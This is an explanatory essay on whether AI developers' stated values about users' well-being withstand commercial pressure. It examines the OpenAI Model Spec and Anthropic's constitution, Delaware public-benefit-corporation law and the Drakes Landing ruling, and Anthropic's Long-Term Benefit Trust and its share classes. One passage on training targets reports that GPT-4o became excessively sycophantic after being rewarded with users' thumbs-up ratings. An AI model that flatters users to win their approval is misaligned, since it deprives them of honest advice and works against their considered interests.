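# How to judge whether an AI developer's account of human goods is protected from commercial pressure

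## What has to be protected, and when a safeguard can be said to have held

Companies that build AI models increasingly write value specifications, documents stating how a model should behave and what it should care about. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes one called a constitution. These documents also contain views about what is good for people, for instance on whether it is good for a lonely person to rely on a chatbot for company. A developer's account of goods is what the developer considers good for people, as written in its documents and as trained into its models.

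AI developers need revenue, and earning it can conflict with their account of human goods. A chatbot that flatters may keep more subscribers than one that gives unwelcome advice. Founders, lawyers and legislators have devised safeguards against this commercial pressure, from special corporate charters to disclosure laws. Judging those safeguards takes care because a developer can change its account of goods in several places without changing the text on its website.

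### What the documents hold to be good for users

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI announced on October 29 that it had rebuilt the Spec on five values. The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open about its work, support human agency, and act with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those the model's work affects.

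The passage most relevant to users' well-being concerns the gap between what people want now and what they would want on reflection. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes it at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI writes that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" falls short where people most need its abilities, and that GPT should consider "how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences" or a chance to think more slowly. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model may raise that possibility, but it may not treat its guess that the user would reconsider as a decision the user has made.

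Anthropic addresses the same gap in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add real value to our lives, not out of compulsion. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

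So both companies hold that a person's momentary approval is a poor guide to that person's good. This matters commercially because the things a company can most easily measure (ratings, clicks, renewals, minutes of use) mostly record momentary approval. Both documents also leave a good deal to judgment, including when reliance has become unhealthy, and the people who make that judgment usually work for the developer.

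### Four layers, each of which can bend alone

A developer's account of human goods is found in four places: the published text, the training target, the metrics used to decide launches, and the features of the product around the model.

Anyone can read the published text, but a small edit to it can matter a great deal. OpenAI gives each section of the Spec a level of authority. In the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), nobody outside the company could override a root-level rule, but developers, the business customers who build on OpenAI's models, could explicitly switch off a developer-level default. According to the *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a root-level section that month called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Suppose a maker of companion apps offered OpenAI a large contract, and OpenAI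 lowered that section to a developer-level default. The edit would not immediately change the model, the launch tests or ChatGPT, but the next model, trained toward the new text, would let the customer turn the protection off.

Although the contract is hypothetical, changes of level have happened. In October 2026 OpenAI moved its section on controlling side effects from root level to user level. It also removed the sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious", and described the removals as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz regretted these changes but did not attribute any of them to revenue.

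The training target is what the training process rewards. Developers score answers with graders, which can be people or models, and collect preference data, which records the answers people liked better. Training then shifts the model toward whatever scores well. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became excessively sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how closely models follow their developers' specifications, quotes OpenAI conceding that its Spec explicitly discouraged such behavior. The training target had changed without any change to the Spec's text. OpenAI did not describe a commercial motive, and a thumbs-up is not a payment. But the episode shows how commercial pressure could affect training, since answers that earn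 a thumbs-up by pleasing users also give them a reason to return and subscribe.

A mismatch between the published text and the model's behavior is weak evidence of commercial pressure by itself, because training can miss its aim for many innocent reasons. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that in October 2026 OpenAI still acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. How the company closes the gap deserves more attention. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that when training teaches behavior at odds with the Spec, the company works to adjust either the behavior or the Spec. Adjusting the Spec is sometimes right, but the company could also end up changing the published text to match a training target that commercial pressure had distorted.

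Launch metrics are the measures a company uses to choose between a new model or setting and the old one. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It made a further small cut in February, after testing. OpenAI described such changes as a search for the best balance between quality and speed. Shorter reasoning also uses less computing, which the company pays for, though OpenAI did not give this as a reason. OpenAI did not need to reword the Spec or retrain the model to make the change. If it had decided by how well users' choices turned out a month later, it might have decided differently.

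Metrics can also work in users' favor. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitors had detected a rise in flagged content. That October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced new benchmarks for emotional reliance and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut undesired responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. A public statement that a product improves its users' lives, or does not harm them, is a well-being claim. Anthropic has made such claims about reducing sycophancy in Claude and about how Claude handles conversations on suicide.

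Product features are everything that surrounds the model, including memory, notifications, advertising and the choice of which customers get which version. OpenAI states that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product. It has committed to optimizing the model's responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit users. But a developer could sell the space beneath each answer. If someone asked how to get out of debt, a payday lender's offer might appear below the model's careful and honest advice. The page as a whole would then steer a worried person toward an expensive loan, even if the text, the training target and the launch metrics were all unchanged.

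Subscription tiers raise a similar problem for reviewers. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also made GPT-6 less flattering in chat for Free, Go and signed-out users. It left the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans unchanged, according to the release note copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The note does not explain the difference, and there may be an ordinary technical reason, but a reviewer who tested only the model on Plus or Pro would have missed the change.

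### How hard the money presses

Anthropic is a useful example because it had to disclose its finances to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), more than the $16.3 billion it took in over the first half of the year. It still made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter.

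*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, which is much larger than the loss. Nearly all of it is for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion Anthropic would bring in over four quarters at the third-quarter rate, and salaries are extra. The share sale left the company with about $117 billion, which can cover a shortfall for a while. Over the longer run, Anthropic can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast.

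Some of the financing also depends directly on growth. The contracts filed with the offering allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one. Zinner reports that only $10 billion of Google's conditional financing remained after Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Broadcom, which leases computing equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, added to the principal each quarter, and a debt growing at that rate doubles in about eight years.

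None of this shows that a supplier has pressured Anthropic over how Claude treats people, a point Zinner makes explicitly. The new shares that suppliers bought carry no vote on general matters. But managers who know that next year's computing depends on this year's sales are under indirect pressure even if Google asks for nothing. Competitors add to that pressure. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, wondered in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink some of their guardrails as open Chinese models with fewer restrictions gain ground.

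The kind of commercial pressure a developer faces depends on who pays it. A developer that makes money from users' attention has an incentive to make conversations longer and more agreeable. If it sells to businesses instead, the incentive is to have the product do what the client orders, even when the client's interests differ from those of the client's own customers.

### The four-part test

Kreps also remarked that the real test of a public-benefit promise comes when keeping it is costly. That is the right place to start, but cost alone does not show that a safeguard did anything. A revenue conflict is a decision in which following the account of goods would cost the developer money it could otherwise expect. A safeguard held in such a conflict if all of the following are true:

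1. There was a real revenue conflict.
2. Somebody used the safeguard, or it was binding, meaning that it ruled out the profitable option whether or not anyone invoked it.
3. The company took the costlier course.
4. The safeguard explains that choice better than the founders' own preference or the threat of bad publicity does.

An invented case shows what each part requires. A company called Alder sells a study companion to adults. Under its value specification, the model should encourage users to keep up their friendships. Engineers test a new version on 50,000 subscribers for eight weeks. Cancellations fall so far that the finance staff forecast an extra $40 million a year, but a survey in the trial finds that users are confiding less in their friends. Alder's bylaws let a three-person panel, whose members own no Alder stock, stop any release. The panel votes two to one to stop this one,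 and Alder keeps the old version.

The conflict was real, because the forecast and the survey both existed before the vote. If the forecast had shown no gain, Alder would have given up nothing by dropping the new version, and we could learn nothing about the panel from the refusal. The panel also clearly used its power. If it could only advise, its memo might still count as use of a safeguard, but it would be harder to show that the memo determined the outcome.

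An assessor should check at the vote, and again some months later, whether Alder took the costlier course. A company that drops a feature in March and releases it under another name in August has given up five months of extra revenue, a much smaller sacrifice than its March announcement implied.

The last part of the test, whether the outcome would have been different without the safeguard, is the hardest to judge. Suppose Alder's chief executive had argued in writing for the release, and no journalist knew about the trial. The new version would have shipped if there had been no panel, so the panel held. If the founder, who controls the company, had also told staff a week before the vote that this version would never go out, the vote and the lost $40 million would be the same. But the case would not show that the panel can hold, because the founder would have stopped the release without it.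 A safeguard has to work when the person in charge wants the money, and even a conscientious founder may sell the company, retire or have a change of mind.

The test undercounts deterrence. If Alder's managers know the panel will say no, they may never propose the harmful version, and then no conflict appears on any record. A safeguard that works this way could be the most effective of all and still never pass, so a safeguard that does not pass has not necessarily failed. It failed if there was a real conflict, the safeguard applied, and the company took the money anyway. If no conflict has come to light, it is untested. If the company took the costlier course and nobody outside can tell why, the case is unresolved. Unresolved cases will be common because much of the evidence for the fourth part is in emails and board minutes.

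Five kinds of safeguard are in use or on offer:

- Public-benefit charters turn a developer into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' money, the interests of people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter.
- Mission guardians have power over a company, a duty to its mission and no financial stake in it; Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the plainest example, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation plays a comparable role at OpenAI.
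- Published value specifications give outsiders a text to criticize and to compare with what the model does.
- Independent reviewers test a developer's well-being claims without depending on the developer for the answer.
- Legal mandates oblige developers to disclose certain facts, or to prove certain claims, whether or not they wish to.

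## Public-benefit charters: what they allow, and who can enforce them

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. Delaware created the form in 2013, and its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's corporation law. These rules give directors a great deal of freedom and let very few people challenge how directors use it.

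### The balancing duty and the protection around it

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Nearly anything qualifies, because Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any group or interest other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Its examples range from religion to technology.

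The main duty is in section 365, which requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the named public benefit. The section sets no weights, order of priority or minimum. One board might give up a tenth of its revenue to protect lonely users while another gives up nothing, and both could describe the result as a balance.

Users count mainly as people affected by the company's conduct, whose "best interests" directors must weigh. That phrase is promising for users because it sounds closer to what people would want on reflection than to what they click on. A lawyer could argue that a flattering model fails users' best interests even if they enjoy it, but Delaware's courts have not yet ruled on such an argument.

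The same section protects directors who get the balance wrong. They owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. A user harmed by a chatbot may have a claim under other laws, but not under this one. A director satisfies the duty to stockholders if the decision was informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

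A director can own the company's stock and still count as "disinterested", unless owning it would create a conflict of interest at an ordinary company. A director with $50 million of stock could vote to release a more habit-forming product, expect to gain from the vote, and normally still count as disinterested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict is also not treated as bad faith or a breach of loyalty when deciding whether the director must pay damages. Many Delaware charters excuse directors from damages for anything less serious than bad faith or disloyalty, so a director who ignored users would probably owe no damages.

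### The first test in court

In July 2026 a Delaware court applied these provisions directly for the first time, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, sets out the facts. Two funds held $108.9 million of MPower's debt and about a quarter of its common stock. When MPower ran short of cash early in 2025, the funds offered new financing that let them convert debt into stock at $2.25 a share, far below the price in the company's previous funding round. Full conversion would give them 85% of the company.

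Three independent directors hired their own lawyers and a financial adviser, had the adviser look for other deals, and approved the offer. Other stockholders sued, alleging that the search had not been serious.

The complaint would have had a stronger legal basis at an ordinary company, where directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available under a doctrine named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone is inconsistent with their duty to balance. Cook left open whether judges should review a sale of control more closely than usual when the company is a PBC. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that judges applying this closer review would ask whether the directors' balance fell outside the range of reasonableness.

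The protection in section 365 was enough for Cook to dismiss the case without settling that point. The stockholders conceded that the three directors were disinterested, and they did not argue that the deal was so one-sided that no reasonable person would accept it. Their remaining claim was that the directors were uninformed, but their complaint discussed only price, not the student borrowers or the public benefit.

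The investors who brought this case wanted more money, and nobody asked the court whether the deal was good for students, so the decision gives no guidance on how much weight a board should give students' interests. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, conclude that an informed, disinterested board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. They are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which is counsel to Anthropic on its share offering, but nothing in the ruling contradicts them. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sound advice for directors, but it also suggests that a page of minutes about users could do much to protect a decision that went against their interests.

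According to Morrison Foerster, the reasoning requires a plaintiff who calls a decision uninformed to plead an unreasonable failure to become informed "as to all three" interests. A later court will have to choose between two readings of this requirement, and its choice could matter a great deal to users. Suppose a board studied its revenue forecasts closely but never looked at evidence that the product was isolating people. If the plaintiff has to show that the board was uninformed about every interest, the complaint fails, since boards nearly always know about their finances. If the plaintiff only has to address the overall balance and show a serious gap somewhere in it, the complaint might succeed.

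### Who may sue, in numbers

Under Section 367, only shareholders who own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balance. For companies listed on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and shares worth at least $2 million on the day of filing. Users, employees, charities and public officials have no standing unless they meet that threshold.

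For a large company, the 2% and $2 million thresholds are very far apart. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives a valuation of $965 billion from the private funding round in May, 2% of which is about $19.3 billion of stock. This is an approximation, because the statute counts shares, not dollars, and there are several classes of stock. Now that Anthropic is listed, $2 million is enough, or about 24,100 shares at the $83 offer price. Listing made the minimum stake more than 9,000 times smaller. It also lowers the minimum, though by less, at any other PBC worth over $100 million, the size at which 2% equals $2 million.

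Small shareholders can also combine their holdings. At the offer price, 241 people with 100 shares each could meet the requirement. If the price halved, they would need twice as many shares, because the requirement depends on the shares' value on the day of filing.

The plaintiff's motive doesn't matter under the statute, so a foundation worried about teenagers and a hedge fund worried about margins can both use the lower threshold. I still expect it to help the hedge fund more.

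Professional investors routinely hold $2 million of a large company's stock, but few charities do. Stockholders usually bring such cases as derivative suits, which means they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. An investor who says the board gave up $40 million to protect users can point to a loss. If the board instead made $40 million by harming users, the company has lost nothing, so the plaintiff can only ask for an order changing the decision.

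Plaintiffs in derivative suits must generally have owned stock when the board made the decision they challenge, so a charity that learns of a harmful feature after its launch cannot buy shares and sue over the launch. Anyone who does sue also faces the protection that defeated MPower's stockholders.

Mission guardians differ in whether they meet this rule's thresholds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that has no economic rights and cannot be sold, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. On a plain reading, that share meets neither threshold, so the Trust has to rely on its power over board seats. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at approximately $130 billion, which would exceed 2% of any company worth less than $6.5 trillion. But the Foundation also appoints the directors, and it would be simpler to replace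 them than to sue.

### What the purpose clauses promise users

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity.

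Neither statement mentions users, well-being, dependence or honesty. Anthropic's wording covers how the company develops and maintains AI, so "responsible" could apply to the way it runs a product today. OpenAI's wording concerns an outcome and ties it to AGI, which means AI with broadly human-level abilities, though people dispute the exact definition. But OpenAI's "all of humanity" suggests that benefits for some people do not excuse leaving others out, while Anthropic's "long-term" leaves more room for accepting present harm for the sake of future good.

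That trade is a real risk for users. An executive could argue that a companion product that keeps people talking late into the night pays for safety research, and that the research will benefit humanity for centuries. The executive might be sincere. A director who wanted to reject the argument could not rely on a purpose clause this broad and would have to appeal to the best interests of the people affected.

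Companies can also rewrite their public-benefit clauses. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, looked at copies of Anthropic's charter that Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the State of Delaware. In the 2021 version, the company promised to develop AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions replaced this wording. "Cultural" and "social" improvement would have given someone worried about loneliness slightly more to cite, although nothing in the documents links the change to money.

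Suppose Alder, the invented maker of a study companion, is a listed PBC with a purpose clause like Anthropic's and no review panel. Its directors read the forecast of $40 million in extra revenue and the survey showing that users confide less in their friends, discuss both for an hour, and approve the release. A stockholder who sued for breach would almost certainly lose, because the directors were informed and a reasonable person could have agreed with them.

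The stockholder would have a better case if management had kept the survey from the board and the directors had never asked about users, or if a director had secretly owned part of a supplier that profited from the release. In both cases, the fault is in how the directors reached the decision. A stockholder has hardly any legal way to prove that a careful board cared too little about users.

### Anthropic as judge of its own benefit

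Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps added that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble might not ask the right questions about what public benefit means. Much of this leeway comes from Delaware law. A public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under section 366, the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company then reports facts based on those standards and assesses its own success.

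The facts must be objective, which rules out pure advertising. But a board could choose to report accurate counts of published safety papers and free accounts for schools, and never measure whether heavy users sleep less or see fewer friends. Fried and Reiter argue that benefiting society is a more open-ended goal than profit, which makes it hard to reward anyone for pursuing it. Directors can check the share price daily, but they have no comparable measure of how users' lives are going.

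Delaware does not require a PBC to publish its statement, so a private company can comply fully without any outsider knowing. This makes it hard to count how many PBCs meet the duty, since a company with no statement on its website may still have sent one to its stockholders. Listing on a stock exchange helps somewhat, because a statement sent to every stockholder of a large public company will not stay private for long. Section 366 also lets a company require itself, in its charter or bylaws, to report more often, publish the statement, or use an outside standard or certification.

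Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, sees monitoring as Anthropic's weak point. Gadinis, who teaches corporate law, credits the company with writing rules early and explaining its decisions, but notes that insiders in past corporate scandals knew of the trouble well before outsiders did. A benefit statement that the company designs and grades itself would do little to help outsiders learn of problems sooner.

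### How a company can leave the form

A charter protects users only as long as the company keeps it. Delaware once made certain changes harder. The 2017 edition of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* had a section on special votes and appraisal rights for certain amendments and mergers. Appraisal rights let dissenting stockholders have a court value their shares. The present section 363 contains neither the special votes nor the appraisal rights. A public benefit corporation that wants to drop its status now generally follows the ordinary process for amending a charter, in which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it.

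At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Unless the charter sets a stricter requirement, their votes would be enough to approve a charter amendment once the board had proposed it. The Trust's influence over the board is therefore a more important obstacle to an amendment than the stockholder vote.

Elon Musk's xAI has already made such an exit, under Nevada law. Peterson, in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*, reported that a late November 2023 filing showed xAI had incorporated as a benefit corporation. Its stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole," according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. The Decoder also described a stricter reporting duty than Delaware's, with a yearly outside assessment and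 a published report.

CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up its public-benefit status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI over its turn toward profit. The public learned of xAI's change more than a year after it happened.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, later absorbed xAI. As Gadinis recounts, SpaceX described the Grok chatbot's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes in its June 2026 prospectus as giving users more flexibility and control, while xAI's business relied heavily on advertising within conversations. A benefit corporation could also have released those modes, so the change of legal status should not be blamed for them. But the episode shows that a company can take on a public-benefit duty and drop it before the duty has visibly constrained anything.

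Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are publicly traded or about to be, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public in 2013 as a conventional corporation and converted in 2021, so some public stockholders have been willing to accept the balancing duty. But a count of today's listed PBCs leaves out any that have abandoned the form, and those listed are all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Their experience is weak evidence about a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments.

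### The room to refuse

The best argument for the charter is that it stops directors from using their duties to stockholders as an excuse for ignoring the public interest. Gadinis illustrated this for the Associated Press with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had believed that Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could also have weighed the sale's effect on the public.

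*Drakes Landing* strengthened this argument in July 2026, because the court confirmed that PBC directors need not take the highest price. Some lawyers call the form a "sweet pill," a defense against a buyer who offers more money but does not support the mission. For an AI developer, that buyer might be an advertising company that wants the chatbot for its audience.

The charter adds less when the company is not being sold. Directors of an ordinary company may already turn down profitable products if they believe that doing so will make the company more valuable in the long run. A board could reject a flattering model because scandals drive away business customers, and a court would be unlikely to interfere. The PBC form matters when directors expect the refusal to lose money permanently and say so. Delaware law allows directors of a PBC to favor users over stockholders openly in this way,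 but does not allow directors of an ordinary company to do so.

Directors may also choose the more profitable option, and the law protects that decision just as well. A charter on its own will therefore rarely pass the four-part test. When directors refuse the profitable option, their own convictions usually explain the refusal better than the charter does. A charter can still be necessary for another safeguard to work, since a guardian who appoints conscientious directors needs a law that lets them act on their conscience.

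### A checklist for reading a charter

1. **Look for users in the purpose clause.** Try to name one profitable product decision that the clause would forbid. If you cannot, the clause will not restrain the board.
2. **Compare earlier versions.** Order the old certificates from the state, as Stein-Perlman did, and note what the company removed and when.
3. **Find any rule that replaces the ordinary balance.** OpenAI's charter, for example, tells directors to consider only the mission on safety and security questions. Check whether users' everyday well-being falls within such a rule.
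4. **Check the optional reporting duties.** See whether the charter or bylaws require a public statement, a yearly one, or an outside standard, and who can repeal the requirement.
5. **Read the latest benefit statement for measures that could have come out badly.** A company that reports only what it has donated or published has not tested its effect on users.
6. **See what happens to directors who fail to balance.** The charter can make such a failure a breach of loyalty. If it is silent, assume that directors will not pay damages.
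7. **Count the votes needed to change the purpose or drop PBC status.** Then find out who holds them.
8. **Name a stockholder who could sue for users' sake.** That holder needs enough stock, must usually have owned it before the decision, and must be willing to pay for a case that may recover no money.

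## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: who appoints the board and who can overrule it

A charter allows directors to give up money for users' sake, but someone has to choose directors who will. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the seven directors. Since the company listed its shares in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled the election of the other three, and the employees may have the final say over one of the Trust's four.

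### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

An ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead. Anthropic announced in 2023 that it had organized the Trust as a purpose trust under Delaware common law, with the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance Delaware law requires of its directors, so they work under the same broad wording as the directors. A Claude user who thinks the trustees have failed cannot sue them as a beneficiary.

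Anthropic justified the Trust by pointing to externalities, the good and bad effects of a transaction on people outside it. It reasoned that customers, workers and suppliers can often negotiate terms that reflect their interests, but the general public cannot. It expected the trustees to focus mainly on extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from future models, and to stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy.

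This reasoning doesn't fit the account of goods well. The constitution has passages on engagement and emotional support because people do not always choose what they would want on reflection, whereas Anthropic's theory is that customers, including lonely subscribers, can largely look after themselves. A product could leave millions of paying users worse off without causing the kind of event that the Trust's designers had in mind. The trustees' duty covers those users as people affected by the company's conduct, but Anthropic did not expect the trustees to spend much time on them.

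### Who the trustees are

The Trust has five places. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and only one of them, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Shah chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in the summer of 2026 and Stubbs in October. The fifth place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

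According to Zinner, existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Investors have no vote in these decisions, which is the main purpose of the arrangement. But four or five people who pick their own colleagues can gradually stop disagreeing with one another, and short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who keeps objecting.

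Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can leave the Trust for an executive job there. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient toward the company as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to please management, even without owning stock. A ban on taking paid work at the company for some years after leaving the Trust would remove that reason.

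The Trust's membership also affects which problems it is likely to notice. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. None of the current four made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. None specializes in loneliness, dependence or consumer protection either. Shah's time at GiveWell may be the most relevant experience, because evaluating charities means asking whether a program improves people's lives.

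### Five classes of stock

Anthropic told investors that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of common stock, three of which exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors, with a check on one seat | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
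| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other holders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The two special shares carry votes on different matters, so their votes can't be meaningfully added together. The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote on who fills a Class T seat, and the Trust has no vote on ordinary stockholder proposals. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' percentage. Even if public investors buy a claim to a large part of the company's profits, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing as quoted by Lichtenberg.

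Class N matters most for the suppliers described earlier, Amazon and Google. By Zinner's reading of the prospectus, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, all of it Class N. A supplier that wanted a more habit-forming Claude could not vote for directors who favored that, so it would have to apply pressure through its contracts. Class N stock generally converts to voting Class A stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it.

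The founders, by contrast, have both votes and a financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price. The pledge weakens their personal motive to put revenue first, but they would still have a financial interest, which trustees are meant not to have. They may also want revenue for reasons other than personal wealth, such as paying for research.

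### The fourth seat

The Trust needs all four of its seats for a majority on the seven-member board, which makes a check on one of them, reported in October 2026, especially important. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that one of the four Class T directors is a "designated" director. When the Trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes the designated director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Zinner's account of the final prospectus also describes an additional approval requirement for one Trust seat.

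If the check works as reported, the Trust and the founders are each sure of three seats, and the employees can settle a dispute over the seventh. The committee apparently cannot fill that seat with its own candidate, but it may not need to, because a refusal that leaves the seat empty is enough to take away the Trust's majority.

The limit on removal could matter more than the limit on nomination. A designated director might join the board with the Trust's full support and then, after two years, regularly vote with management to release products that are too effective at holding users' attention. If the trustees want to replace the director, the committee can object because bad judgment about users isn't misconduct, and the director stays if the employees agree with the committee.

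At least one founder, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Stock exchanges normally want independent directors to handle nominations, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over its board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Amodei on the nominating committee, which allows an executive to help decide whether to challenge the Trust's choice.

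Employees' votes are hard to predict. Many joined because of the company's stated mission, and they see the product up close. They also tend to own stock, and their jobs depend on sales. Rijo found that holders lose the special employee stock if they go to work for a rival. This keeps competitors' staff out of the vote, but it also excludes people who left for a rival because they disagreed with the company's direction. An employee vote is a sensible check on trustees who have lost touch with the company, but it is a weaker protection against commercial pressure because employees gain when revenue grows.

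### Who could end the Trust

The Trust itself can be abolished. According to 凤凰网, it lasts until holders of 85% of the common stock vote to end it, or until the Trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. That report predates the offering and does not specify which votes count toward the 85%, which leaves unclear who holds the power to end the Trust.

The table shows estimates for three readings, assuming that the offering did not change the threshold. If the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's charitable fund are about 5% of the company, as Lichtenberg reports, then the founders' 1.7 billion Class A shares are roughly a tenth of all stock and about a seventh of Class A.

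| Votes that count toward 85% | Could outside holders reach it without the founders? | What would the founders need? |
|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A together | No. They have at most 49.9% | About 70% of Class A votes, their own included |
| Class A only | Only if almost every one of them agreed | About 82% of the Class A shares they do not own |
| Class A and Class N, share for share | Only if almost every one of them agreed | Support from Amazon or Google, since the two together could block |

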